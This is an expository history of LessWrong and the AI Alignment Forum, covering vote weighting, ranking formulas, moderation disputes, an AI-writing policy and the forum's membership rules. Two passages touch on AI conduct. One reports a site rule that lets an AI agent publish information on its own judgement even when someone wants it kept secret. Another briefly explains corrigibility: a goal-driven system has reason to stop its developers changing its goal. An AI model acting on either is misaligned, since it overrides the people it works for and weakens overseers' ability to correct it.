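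Some weighting seems easy to justify, if only because it makes a crowd of new accounts less useful to an attacker. Steep weighting is harder to justify. Another user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what a maximum of 16 achieves that a maximum of 2 or 4 would not, and a commenter on *Vote power should scale with karma* asked whether there was any evidence that heavy scaling works better than light scaling. On LessWrong the objection applies mainly to strong votes, since normal votes differ only by a factor of two.

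One could test part of this question by checking whether the early votes of high-karma users predict which posts readers still value years later, and whether newcomers' votes predict it less well. The site's yearly review of old posts could provide the later ratings, but the plan for the first review let only users with at least 1,000 karma rate posts, so the test would partly compare established users with themselves.

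### Ranking by karma and age

Karma alone would leave the same popular posts at the top forever. LessWrong therefore adopted the formula of Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, gives its simple form:

score = (*P* − 1) / (*T* + 2)^1.8

*P* is the number of points, *T* is the post's age in hours, and subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. On LessWrong the points are karma, so votes with more weight have more effect on the ranking. The figures here use Hacker News's constants, and LessWrong may use different ones.

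Take a post with 100 karma that is 48 hours old and one with 20 karma that is 12 hours old:

- Older post: 99 / 50^1.8 = 0.087
- Newer post: 19 / 14^1.8 = 0.164

The newer post ranks higher with a fifth of the karma. Its advantage is temporary because the 36-hour age gap matters less as both posts get older. If nobody votes again, the older post retakes the lead about ten hours later. After a full day, the older post scores 0.043 and the newer one 0.027.

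*How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives a fuller version of the formula that also raises the points to the power 0.8, which reduces the advantage of very high totals, and multiplies the result by penalties. One penalty applies to controversial stories with more than 40 comments.

Early votes matter a lot under either version. A two-hour-old post with 10 karma has a score of 0.74 in the simple form. A strong upvote from one user with 25,000 karma raises the score to 1.57, which could move the post above others that many more people have upvoted.

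The ranking also depends on topic. Users can raise or lower the karma that the formula assigns to posts with a given tag, and by default the site boosts posts about rationality and about understanding the world. The team introduced that default when posts about AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

### Bringing back older posts

The Hacker News formula suits a news site, but Habryka had wanted writing on LessWrong to feel timeless. *LW Frontpage Experiments!* (2024) acknowledges that new visitors saw mostly posts from the past week or two, which were very unlikely to be the best ones for them to read, and that authors had a strong incentive to discuss whatever was latest. In April 2024 the team began testing personal recommendations from Recombee, an outside company, based on each person's reading and voting history.

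*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* recounts that, in the first results, people in the test group clicked on posts 20–30% more often than the control group. This looked excellent, but the system had achieved it by showing them the most clickbait-like titles, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...". Votes did not correct the problem, because people voted on these posts at least as often as on others.

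The team made the recommendations rotate faster and required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, 30% between a month and a year, and 20% less than a month. Clicks fell, and the team accepted the drop. It then gave logged-in users a default list that took half its posts from the old ranking and half from the recommendations, though they could still switch back to the old list.

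Personal recommendations work against the single conversation that Salamon argued for. When everyone sees the same frontpage, a user can assume that others have at least noticed a new post's title, and comments gather around the same few posts. Recommendations spread readers across more posts, and authors no longer know when their work will appear or to whom. The team kept the shared half of the list partly for this reason, and it expected curated posts to keep giving people something in common to read.

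### Building a canon

Habryka envied how physics moves its best new ideas from journals into textbooks, so that the next generation learns them before writing its own papers. A LessWrong author in 2017 had no reason to think that even an excellent post would become part of a successor to the Sequences, and Habryka did not expect a ranking formula to preserve good work.

He therefore made sequences a feature that anyone could use. Users can arrange their own or other people's posts in order, and in the 2017 design readers could vote and comment on the sequence as a whole. The feature let people who were good at selecting and arranging posts contribute without writing anything new. The plan was to feature the best and most popular sequences elsewhere on the site. The library now has separate sections for sequences moderators have picked and for the rest.

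The new site also recorded how much of each sequence a person had read, including on the old site. Anyone who finished a sequence could display a small badge beside their username to show others which ideas they had read about. A commenter suggested adding quizzes, because a badge for reading does not prove that the reader understood the material.

The site featured three works above the user-made sequences: the edited Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and *The Codex*, a new selection of Alexander's essays. Habryka wanted a good enough post to be able to enter this canon, and a strong enough argument to be able to change or replace part of it. He expected the three works to change over time and thought a collection of newer ideas might replace the novel. Newer writing has entered the canon through curated sequences, but the FAQ still lists the same three works as the site's core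 readings, so his comparison with textbooks has not held for them as he hoped.

Textbooks are also updated in new editions, while a sequence usually presents posts as they first appeared. The recommendations made this more noticeable by sending people to very old writing. One reader got halfway through a post on misconceptions about OpenAI before noticing that it was two years out of date. Another complained that the site lists the earliest comments first on the oldest posts, so a later note that an experiment had failed to replicate could appear at the bottom of the page. Reversing the order would make those discussions impossible to follow, because they predate threaded replies. Someone suggested putting comments written more than a year after a post in a separate block at the top, and a team member thought that might be the right approach.

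## Moderation and the rules of discussion

On the old site, one persistent user could use the voting system against people he disliked. In 2014 a user called Jiro asked Trike Apps to investigate a run of downvotes on his comments. The company found that a single account, Eugine_Nier, had downvoted more than half of his comments, casting hundreds of votes. Kaj Sotala, who took up the complaint, had agreed to be a moderator only so that he could delete spam. He asked other users what to do, confronted Eugine_Nier and announced a permanent ban.

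One victim of the mass downvoting was unhappy with the ban because it punished the person responsible without making mass downvoting any harder. Users later blamed the banned user for a series of fake accounts, and one user suggested requiring about 250 karma to vote. The administrators switched off downvoting in December 2016, which stopped the harassment but also prevented everyone else from marking down bad comments.

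According to Habryka, trolls and fake accounts were the most common basic complaint about the site by September 2017. He and Arnold built tools that let moderators cancel all of a user's past and future votes, see who had upvoted a post, and find the IP address behind an account, which can show that one person is running several accounts.

### What the rules were meant to protect

Habryka's 2017 plan listed ten features of the old LessWrong that he wanted to keep. People could contribute without formal credentials, and they could sometimes have discussions in which everyone tried to give their true reasons for a belief rather than whatever arguments helped their side. They could draw on personal experience as well as published science, write at whatever length a subject needed, and expect patient readers who knew the Sequences. Habryka thought the old site came close to this more often than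 any other place he knew, though it didn't always succeed.

Several of the new rules correspond to items on this list. The frontpage guideline to explain rather than persuade is meant to keep people giving their real reasons. Keeping divisive topics and community business off the frontpage protects the goals that users share regardless of their politics. New commenters were later advised to argue about ideas rather than people, make concrete predictions and state what would change their minds.

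Habryka also wanted moderators to do more than remove trolls. He planned a group of helpers called the Sunshine Regiment, after a student army in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. These helpers would be able to suspend comment threads temporarily, post warnings in a distinct font and promote good writing. Pace was working on norms that would encourage people to summarise and archive good discussions.

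The reader who had urged the team to interview outside experts and drop its in-jokes disliked the name. Habryka replied that forums fail more often by being boring than by being strange. He observed that most popular forums, like religions, are very weird and have a strong culture of their own.

The critic then said that "rationalist" can refer either to a community of people who want to improve the art of reasoning or to a circle of friends with similar hobbies, favourite books and jokes. The critic feared that the new site would attract people who wanted to join the circle of friends. Another user doubted that the two could be separated so easily. He argued that people rarely become scientists unless they like the culture of academic science, and that this culture may look bland only because it is designed to win grants.

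Habryka's reply is convincing about the site's unusual ways of arguing, which were the point of the project. It is less convincing about the in-jokes, since the team could have renamed the Sunshine Regiment without changing how anyone argued. The popularity of some weird forums is also limited evidence, because nobody counts the ones that failed.

### Authors as moderators

On 18 February 2018 Habryka announced in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* that trusted authors would be able to moderate the comments on their own posts. He wanted them to develop their own norms of discussion and have their own sphere of influence on the site. Many of these authors had moved to personal blogs, where they already had this power.

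The team called the general idea an "archipelago", a set of islands with different rules that share one site. *Meta-tations on moderation towards public archipelago* suggests letting authors mark a comment as off-topic, a milder step than deletion or a ban. The comment would move to a section at the bottom of the page that readers had to click to open.

A commenter in the thread under Habryka's announcement thought that the power to ban relied too much on authors' rationality, because an author has to judge a critic when the author is most likely to be biased. Another commenter defended a public log of moderators' actions as a partial remedy, since anyone who suspected a pattern could check it, even if few people would read it from day to day.

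A dispute in 2023 was a good test of this objection. Duncan Sabien, a prolific author on the site, had written *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, which proposed rules for arguing well, and some users wanted the team to adopt a version of it. Sabien had banned several people from commenting on his posts. One of his critics, Said Achmiz, protested in the replies to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) that nobody should trust rules their critics could not discuss. He calculated that the banned users together had about three times as much karma as Sabien.

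Another user answered that a list of bans proves nothing about whether the rules are good. That is true, but it doesn't address the complaint that readers of the post were missing some of the objections to it. Habryka accepted the practical point and wrote that if the team ever made such rules official, it should publish them in a new post and keep its own ban list.

### The tighter policy for newcomers

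The announcement that prompted this argument was mainly about new users. In the spring of 2023, many people were joining LessWrong to discuss AI, and few of them were particularly attached to the site's standards. Traffic had doubled in a year, and a team member noticed he was downvoting many more first posts than before. Yudkowsky had also just written about AI in *Time* magazine, and some of the visitors who followed came to call the site's users a doomsday cult.

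*LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced two changes that would take effect almost immediately. Users would need a small amount of karma, somewhere between 1 and 10 points, to vote. Comments by new users would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. A team member also proposed limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week, with more freedom for those whose writing readers upvoted.

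The team compared LessWrong to a university, which has undergraduates learning and professors doing research but doesn't admit everyone who applies. Habryka had used a similar comparison in 2017 to argue that the site should let newcomers write naive posts, but by 2023 the team was deciding whether to allow some posts of that kind.

It advised newcomers to treat a first post like an admissions essay and to make the main point clear in about three sentences. Fiction and long manifestos were likely to fail, partly because moderators couldn't judge them quickly. Posts about AI faced a higher standard because there were so many. It advised anyone whose AI post fell short to read for about 16 hours, think about one unanswered question for another four, and then write again. The team was content to lose people with confused views who wouldn't do those 20 hours of work. A draft of the site's guide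 for newcomers, *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, was a little more lenient, since it let strength in one respect make up for weakness in another.

The team knew that rejecting weak criticism could lead to groupthink. One user asked the team to distinguish people who repeat an old objection from people who challenge a basic assumption. The draft message to rejected authors advised critics to address the reasons why LessWrong's users hold a view, and promised that moderators would try not to reject posts merely because they disagreed with them. Still, this standard is hard on outsiders, since a specialist in another field may have a good objection but not want to spend days finding out whether somebody on LessWrong has already answered it.

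In May 2023 the team made its moderation decisions easier to check. Until then, it had either let a bad first post through for users to vote down or blocked it out of sight, where nobody could notice if the moderators were wrong. *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes a compromise in which a team member reviews every new user's first post or comment, and those that fail go on a public list, usually with a reason. Common reasons include muddled reasoning, elementary points about AI, an unclear introduction and ignorance of earlier discussion.

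The team thought this might even make newcomers less afraid to write, because a moderator would now give quick feedback on a weak first post, instead of many users downvoting it. One reader who looked through the list found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and an author who heard voices at night. Reading it increased his respect for the moderators. In 2026 the departing head of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that her site should copy the feature, although fewer people would post there as a result.

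In *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong*, a team member estimated that screening took a couple of person-hours a day while the new tools were still being built, with the volume rising. The team therefore relied increasingly on rate limits, which let a person keep writing but only at long intervals.

A restricted user complained in *What's with all the bans recently?* (2024) that moderators were in effect banning people without warning or explanation. He examined the records of about twenty restricted users, and most seemed to him to be making a sincere effort. He had expected to find moderators punishing people who doubted the dangers of AI, but many of the restricted users were very worried about AI. He also noted that one badly received comment could keep someone restricted indefinitely, because an automatic limit was based on the person's last 20 comments and many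 people never wrote another 20.

A moderator explained that the latest restrictions came from an experimental rule. The software flagged users whose negatively scored comments had received five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma. Moderators reviewed each case and imposed a limit in 60% of them. The moderator admitted that the rule didn't have an amazing record so far. The rule also gave established users a second kind of influence over newcomers, in addition to their heavier votes.

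Habryka defended the restrictions but agreed that the team had given established users too little chance to contest them. He judged people by their effect on discussion and did not give credit for effort. In his experience, a second or third round of feedback rarely helped, except with teenagers and people still learning English. He thought moderators owed long-standing users an explanation but owed new ones relatively little. He preferred precedents to fixed laws because people go as close as they can to any clear line. He wanted users to protest if moderators punished someone for an opinion rather than for how the person had reached it.

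### Text written by language models

Much of the screening soon concerned AI-generated text. In March 2025 the team published *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots). Established users could get help from a model if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited output could go in a labelled section that readers had to open. First-time writers could not use any AI-written text.

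Under the policy, an AI agent normally needs a human co-author who takes responsibility for the post. An agent may publish alone if it has information that is not widely known and good reason to believe that releasing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. This exception applies even if someone wants the information kept secret.

The rule about style turned out to be a near-total ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. In March 2026 the team replaced most of the policy. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put AI output in a visibly different block that names the model. AI output includes text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, as well as text that a model wrote and a person edited. Authors may still use a model to find facts or develop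 arguments, as long as they write the words themselves.

The team's main argument is that readers treat a post as testimony. Readers take a sentence such as "I was surprised by this result" as evidence about the author's mind, and they may ask why the author is so confident. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may reread it and realize they aren't confident at all. Editing by a model can cause the same problem, because it adds qualifications and changes words in ways that authors often don't notice.

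To enforce the rule, the team extended automatic screening to established users and lowered the threshold for rejecting posts. A detector scores the text outside the labelled blocks, and the software rejects any post that scores above the threshold. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement gives the number of rejected submissions.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of AI help alike. He often dictates a full draft, has a model tidy it in his own style and then edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his most widely read posts as AI output, and he expected readers to take that label as a sign that they could skip the posts. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

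Habryka replied that dictation followed by light editing was fine, and another moderator reported that all four posts Nanda listed scored zero on the detector. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by every word. Habryka didn't trust authors to judge this correctly, and said that even experienced users often got it wrong.

One moderator wanted to go further than the official policy. He was more worried about the effect on the site's culture, and thought AI-generated text should look like a quotation so that people skimming a post would not mistake it for the author's own words.

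The exchange with Nanda suggests that moderators apply the rule more loosely than they wrote it. Enforcement depends heavily on whether text looks or scores like a model's. That catches careless users, but an author who disguises a model's prose well enough can still pass it off as testimony. In 2025 a team member had warned that new submissions were getting harder to tell apart from human writing.

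### The ban of Said Achmiz

The moderators' most difficult cases involved established members rather than newcomers. On 22 August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had joined the community before any of the current moderators, and he was a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, the alternative interface. In 2023 Pace had credited him with doing more to keep LessWrong and the Sequences alive than anyone outside MIRI and the site's team.

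Moderators first warned Achmiz about eight years before they eventually banned him. In April 2023, after a long conflict between Achmiz and Sabien, the team temporarily banned both until they agreed to terms. *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* describes them as two of the most complained-about users since the relaunch, and estimates that the team had spent hundreds of person-hours on how to moderate them. The team then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka had suggested paying him between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his style or comment less.

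In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka describes two ways a forum can go bad. Its members can praise each other and keep every criticism private, as on LinkedIn, or they can sneer at everything and build nothing. He agrees that Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from the first, but thinks Achmiz pushed it towards the second.

Habryka's main complaint was that answering Achmiz took authors too much effort. Achmiz would ask a short question, perhaps requesting a definition or an example, in a way that implied the author had been negligent. Habryka guessed that an adequate answer takes about five times as long to write as such a question. Achmiz would dismiss the answer and ask for more, and if someone objected to the implied judgement, he would deny having made one. Habryka also thought authors couldn't ignore the questions. Achmiz had written that readers should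 assume an author is ignorant if a request for clarification goes unanswered, and Habryka thought Achmiz's comments conveyed this even to people who had never seen that statement.

Habryka also thought the votes misled authors. A critical question usually gets upvotes at first, but after about three replies almost the only people still voting are moderators and a few very active users. An author may then mistake their views for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka said he wasn't sure of this, because he hadn't looked at the votes, which moderators do only when they investigate abuse.

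To justify a severe penalty he borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. If an offender gains *G* and has a probability *p* of getting caught, then a penalty deters only if

penalty > *G* / *p*

Habryka thought veiled aggression deserved a harsher response than open insults because it was hard to prove. If an offender gains 10 units from an offence and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty must be above 50 units to deter it. But behaviour that is hard to prove is also easy to misjudge, and a harsher penalty makes each mistake more harmful.

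Zack Davis, a long-standing author and a friend of Achmiz, published the fullest reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, in May 2026. Davis valued Achmiz's willingness to keep saying he didn't understand something until he did, when most people would politely pretend to understand. Davis had once cut a favourite analogy from a post after a long exchange with Achmiz, and thought the post was clearer without it.

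Davis argued that a site can't force people to get their arguments right unless commenters point out errors, including those that authors consider minor. Habryka had reported users' complaints that critics were discouraging and fixated on side issues. Davis noted that none of these complaints was that the critics were wrong.

Davis found the same gap in Habryka's examples. In one, Benjamin Hoffman had claimed that his explanation of yeast would enable a reader to make cider, and Achmiz had pointed to instructions suggesting that simple methods give poor results. Habryka presented this as part of a pattern of insinuation without considering whether Achmiz was right. Davis's objection is persuasive, since an author can hardly complain about a dismissive reply to an argument that deserved dismissal. But it doesn't fully answer Habryka, who was mostly concerned with the cumulative effect of such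 exchanges over years, because even a critic who is right each time can take up more of authors' attention than the corrections are worth.

In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman denied that Achmiz was a major reason why he had stopped using the site, and said that the moderators' clumsy attempt to mediate between him and Sabien was a better candidate. But he also found Achmiz annoying, insulting and poor at judging which demands for rigour mattered. Habryka had described spending years trying to get Achmiz to understand how to comment well. Achmiz said he understood perfectly and disagreed.

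Davis thought authors who disliked Achmiz should have banned him from their own posts. Habryka had tried to rely on this, but Achmiz argued that authors who used the power did so in bad faith and deserved public criticism, and he went back to saying so after his rate limit ended. Habryka thought this defeated the purpose of the tool, since authors suffered socially for using it. Davis's side sees criticising an author who silences critics as a legitimate part of the discussion. This seems to be the main disagreement, and evidence about the tone of particular comments would not settle it.

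Habryka considered a panel of independent judges but decided to take personal responsibility, partly because he thought committees mostly produce decisions that are easy to defend. Only Yudkowsky or the board of the organisation that runs the site could replace him. One user closed his account in protest at the ban, and others told him that his criticism had never had the fault they saw in Achmiz's.

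Habryka wrote that he felt comfortable with so few checks on his power because anyone could leave for the many other places to discuss ideas. Davis replied that the argument for supporting the relaunch had been the opposite, that the community needed one place where everyone would read and answer each other. The closer LessWrong came to being that place, the more a user would lose by being banned.

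## Why a separate forum for alignment research was founded

Salamon wanted people to discuss technical AI safety, among other subjects, in one place. By the time she wrote her essay in 2016, MIRI had already moved part of that discussion to a separate site.

### The Agent Foundations Forum

MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 18 March 2015. According to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), a small group had been posting there privately for several months, including Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, and Paul Christiano. Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* says that many early contributors came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about the subject on LessWrong. MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical work that outsiders could read and eventually contribute to.

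LessWrong was an awkward place to send academics. Those who went there wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory, according to the thread under *New forum for MIRI research*.

MIRI used the name "agent foundations" for its approach of working out the mathematics of goal-directed reasoning before anyone built a very capable machine. One of the forum's topics was logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory leaves out because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real reasoner does. Another topic was corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it. A system with a goal has a reason to stop its developers from changing that goal, even if they made a mistake when they set it.

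Anyone could read MIRI's forum, but joining took several steps. Newcomers logged in with a Facebook account, which reduced spam, and submitted a link to something they had published elsewhere. At first only members could see the link. One Like from a member let other members reply, and a second made the link public. People who submitted good work of their own could then become members. The organisers had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, but MathOverflow had a whole profession to draw on, while newcomers to MIRI's forum had to get both Likes from a small group.

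The rules also excluded general advances in AI and machine learning. One LessWrong user was so annoyed by this that they refused to take part. They said recommendation systems at Google and Facebook were probably showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. They argued that teaching such a system to respect its makers' values would do some good immediately and might also help with the larger problem. They expected human-level AI within 10 to 15 years and doubted that a theory built from scratch would be ready in time.

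A researcher who worked for MIRI replied that the problem is easier if one first assumes unlimited computing power. One could design a safe system around an ideal prediction method that no real computer could run, then ask whether practical methods such as deep learning predict well enough to replace it. The critic thought real AI would be a jumble of special-purpose techniques, so a proof about the ideal system might not apply to it at all.

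Their disagreement about the rules was smaller than it looked. The researcher would have welcomed a post on whether deep learning can learn human values, and wanted to exclude only posts about how well algorithms performed on standard tasks. But a machine-learning specialist who read the rules could easily have concluded that the forum was not for them.

By 2018 the site had become difficult to maintain, and its design made it harder to bring in new researchers. The LessWrong team also thought its scope was too narrow. Agent foundations was one approach among several, and people working on the others needed to be in the same discussion.

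### The founders' reasons

Habryka, Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock built the replacement. They estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field, spread across MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and a few other places. Some of these organisations had blogs, but there was no site meant for all these people to talk to one another. On the sites that hosted discussion, authors could not be sure what their readers already knew.

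The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal instead, but they believed an online forum could review work much faster and more comprehensively. The claim about speed is easy to accept, since readers can criticise a post as soon as it appears. Their case for thoroughness is weaker, because a journal editor assigns reviewers, while a forum post gets only the criticism that readers choose to write.

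The design also had to address a conflict that Habryka thought most sciences face, which he described in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. Specialists need to talk without repeatedly explaining the basics, but a field also needs public discussion so that ideas spread and unknown people can prove themselves. A closed email group like the one on decision theory suits specialists but excludes everyone else.

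The team therefore ran two sites on one database. A limited group of members would write on the Forum, and everything they wrote would also appear on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Members could copy good contributions from LessWrong to the Forum.

This arrangement kept Salamon's single conversation intact for LessWrong readers, because they saw the discussion from both sites. Researchers who read only the Forum would miss most of the replies from everyone else, so during the trial period some of them asked the team to make the LessWrong comments easier to find.

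### The beta

The LessWrong and Agent Foundations teams had discussed the idea for several months before they tested it. The beta was announced on 10 July 2018, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*.

The announcement came in the last week of MIRI's summer fellows programme for current and aspiring alignment researchers. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality had received more than 170 applications for the programme's 30 places. On the day of the announcement, everyone attending stopped other work to turn their ideas into posts for the new site. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists 28 of these posts, on subjects from betting strategy to making machine-learning systems more transparent.

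One reader asked whether this many posts was normal. Others complained that so many at once were hard to digest, and that spacing them out would have brought each author more discussion and encouragement. The organisers hadn't expected so many, since the same exercise a year earlier had produced about two. They had also hoped the fellows would comment on one another's posts that day, but this happened less than they wanted.

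The comment counts on Pace's list give the complaint some support. The 28 posts have about 200 comments, but nearly 30% are on two posts by established MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Eight posts have two comments or fewer, though unknown authors might have had few replies on any day. When participants in the 2019 writing day produced 34 posts in under 24 hours, the team featured them again in batches, beginning with *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1*, to give people a proper chance to read them.

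Researchers also had trouble typing mathematics. One user found that a copied equation stayed linked to the original, so editing one changed the other, and the change became visible only after saving. The old forum had stored posts as plain text, so authors could write in their own software, paste the result in, and later reuse passages in a paper. The new site was at first worse in this respect, but the team added support for equations to its plain-text editor before the official launch.

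### The launch and its three sequences

The AI Alignment Forum left beta on 29 October 2018. The team imported the posts from the Agent Foundations Forum, redirected its old links and planned to close it within weeks.

Habryka wanted the new site to make it easier to start doing alignment research, and thought newcomers needed better introductory material. The team had arranged three sequences by researchers at three organisations, and expected to publish about one post a day for six to eight weeks.

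*Embedded Agency*, by Garrabrant and Demski, asks how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it is trying to change. Simple models of decision-making place the agent outside its environment. A real robot is made of the same material as its surroundings, which can damage or alter it, and it cannot hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists four problems that Garrabrant distinguished within the subject:

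- **Decision theory:** how such an agent should choose.
- **Embedded world-models:** how it can represent a world larger than itself.
- **Robust delegation:** how it can pass its goals to a more capable successor.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to prevent its own parts from working against it.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) calls the sequence the institute's biggest publication on agent foundations that year.

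Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* asks how people could train an AI system to do work that they can't judge without help. In a simple version, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives them to several copies of an AI assistant. The person and the copies together can answer better than one assistant could. A new assistant then learns to give those better answers by itself, and the person repeats the process with the new assistant. Christiano suggests that the intuitions behind the scheme, though much less formal, might matter more than the scheme itself.

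Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote and compiled the third sequence, *Value Learning*. It examines whether an AI system could infer what people value from their behaviour, accurately enough to pursue those values by itself, and what designers should do if it could not. One difficulty is that people make mistakes, so a system that assumes all their behaviour reflects their values will learn the mistakes too. Shah published the conclusion on 3 February 2019, 14 weeks after the launch.

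Shah later explained that he had written the first two parts for readers whose outlook differed from the one he wanted to convey. He thought that the latest 20 or so posts on the Forum, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, all reflected those readers' outlook. The founders had brought several research groups onto one site, but by Shah's count this had not yet produced much variety in outlook.

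The sequences also soon became outdated as introductions. An updated FAQ from 2021, *Welcome & FAQ!*, still recommended all three, along with one newer sequence. One reader followed this advice, started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was listed first, and found it a confusing introduction. Another complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. A third noticed how many of the posts were from 2018 and wondered, in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, whether Christiano had moved on. A member of the team agreed that the list needed updating and offered to use any replacement someone sent in.

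### What the first users wanted

Before the launch, the team surveyed the people it had invited to the open beta, and 34 replied. The team asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and to score how often they wanted each kind. A 5 meant a third of all posts, a 4 meant once every week or two, a 3 once every month or two, a 2 once every three or four months, and a 1 once a year.

| Kind of post | Average score |
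|---|---|
| New theory, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning work, typical of OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion with an uncertain link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Typical forecasting about advanced AI | 2.2 |
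| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

The respondents wanted machine-learning research almost as often as theory, which supports the decision to widen the old forum's scope. (The team had chosen whom to invite, so the result may partly reflect its own view of the field.)

The low score for forecasting is harder to interpret. By 2021, the FAQ listed three of the most upvoted posts, and one was "Are we in an AI overhang?", about whether companies could soon build far larger models. Either readers cared more about forecasts than they had expected, or they made an exception for one that was better than usual.

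The researchers surveyed also rated whether the connection with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant it didn't matter. The median was 3 and the mean was 3.7. Only one person answered below 3, meaning the connection would make them contribute less.

The respondents predicted they would write, in total, 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. By about August 2021 the Forum had roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about 1.9 posts and 8.7 comments a day over the 34 months since the launch. That was almost twice the predicted number of posts and nearly three times the predicted number of comments.

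The totals may include posts that the team imported from the old forum or copied from LessWrong, so this comparison may overstate how far the posting rate exceeded the forecast. But these posts would have to make up about half of the 2,000 to bring the daily rate down to the prediction.

A bigger problem is that the 34 respondents had predicted only their own writing, while several hundred people had contributed by 2021. The prediction implied that each respondent would publish about once every five weeks. If 300 people wrote the 2,000 posts, each averaged about one every five months. The FAQ still listed the membership as 50 to 100, so most contributors to the Forum were not members.

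## Membership, promotion and the dispute over access

Most people whose writing appears on the AI Alignment Forum cannot post there freely. They write on LessWrong, and a member or administrator copies their work to the Forum if they think it is good enough. For the first three years the rules for this were so unclear that even some members misunderstood them. Peter Hase, a doctoral student who had tried and failed to become a member, complained publicly in 2021, and the LessWrong team changed the process that August.

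### How the two sites connect

The sites share accounts, so any LessWrong user can log in to the Forum, where most will see the words "not a member" in the corner of the page. Copying from the Forum to LessWrong is automatic, but someone normally has to choose what is copied in the other direction, a step the team calls promotion.

Habryka pointed out in 2021 that the Forum can have stricter standards than LessWrong but not entirely separate ones, because posting on the Forum always means posting on LessWrong too.

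Every post, comment and user has two scores. LessWrong shows a main karma score, which combines votes from both sites, and a smaller one for Forum karma. The Forum shows only Forum karma, so a comment with 40 karma and 12 Forum karma would appear there with a score of 12. The team kept the scores separate so that Forum karma would reflect what technical researchers thought of an idea, regardless of its popularity with LessWrong's wider readership.

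The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* describes Forum karma as specific to members, but non-members also affect it. According to a reply under the Forum's October 2018 launch FAQ, users can start earning Forum karma and voting on Forum content as soon as anyone promotes something they wrote. Since most contributors were not members, non-members were probably the majority of eligible voters by 2021. Their influence was smaller than their share of voters, because the weight of a Forum vote depends on the voter's Forum karma, and someone with a single promoted comment has very little.

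### What happens to an outsider's comment

Suppose a physics student who comments on LessWrong finds a mistake in a Forum post about decision theory. She can read the post on the Forum but can't comment there freely, so she comments on the LessWrong copy. LessWrong users can vote on her comment and reply straight away, but researchers who read only the Forum don't see it.

A member who likes the comment can promote it. The software also promotes it automatically if a member replies and marks the reply for the Forum, so that Forum readers don't see an answer to a missing comment. One administrator guessed in 2019 that most promoted comments from non-members had been promoted automatically. If so, a comment that provokes an argument is more likely to be promoted than one that is simply correct, since a member may agree with the correct one without replying.

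Promotion gives the student some of a member's rights on the Forum:

| Right | Any LessWrong user | Author of promoted work | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the LessWrong copy of a Forum post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on Forum content and earn Forum karma | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reply on the Forum to comments on one's own promoted work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Post and comment anywhere on the Forum without review | No | No | Yes |
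| Promote other people's work | No | No | Yes |

She can defend her correction on the Forum if a researcher disputes it. But if she notices a mistake in another post, she has to start again on LessWrong.

### How people became members

During the beta in July 2018, a few administrators invited members, and only administrators could copy a LessWrong comment to the Forum. According to the launch FAQ, the team planned to appoint a moderator from each of MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI who could invite new members, because these people would know the field and their own colleagues much better than the site's designers did.

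In the launch announcement, Habryka added that the software would automatically recommend a user to the moderators as a possible member if members often promoted the user's work and gave it a lot of Forum karma. The team also offered a short application form to regular LessWrong contributors and to full-time researchers in neighbouring fields.

An administrator who was about to take over promoting posts and adding members admitted that no one had been paying active attention to either. The administrator had reviewed a backlog of old applications before one of the writing days for MIRI's summer fellows and approved three or four people. One new member asked for an explanation because others wanted to know how to join.

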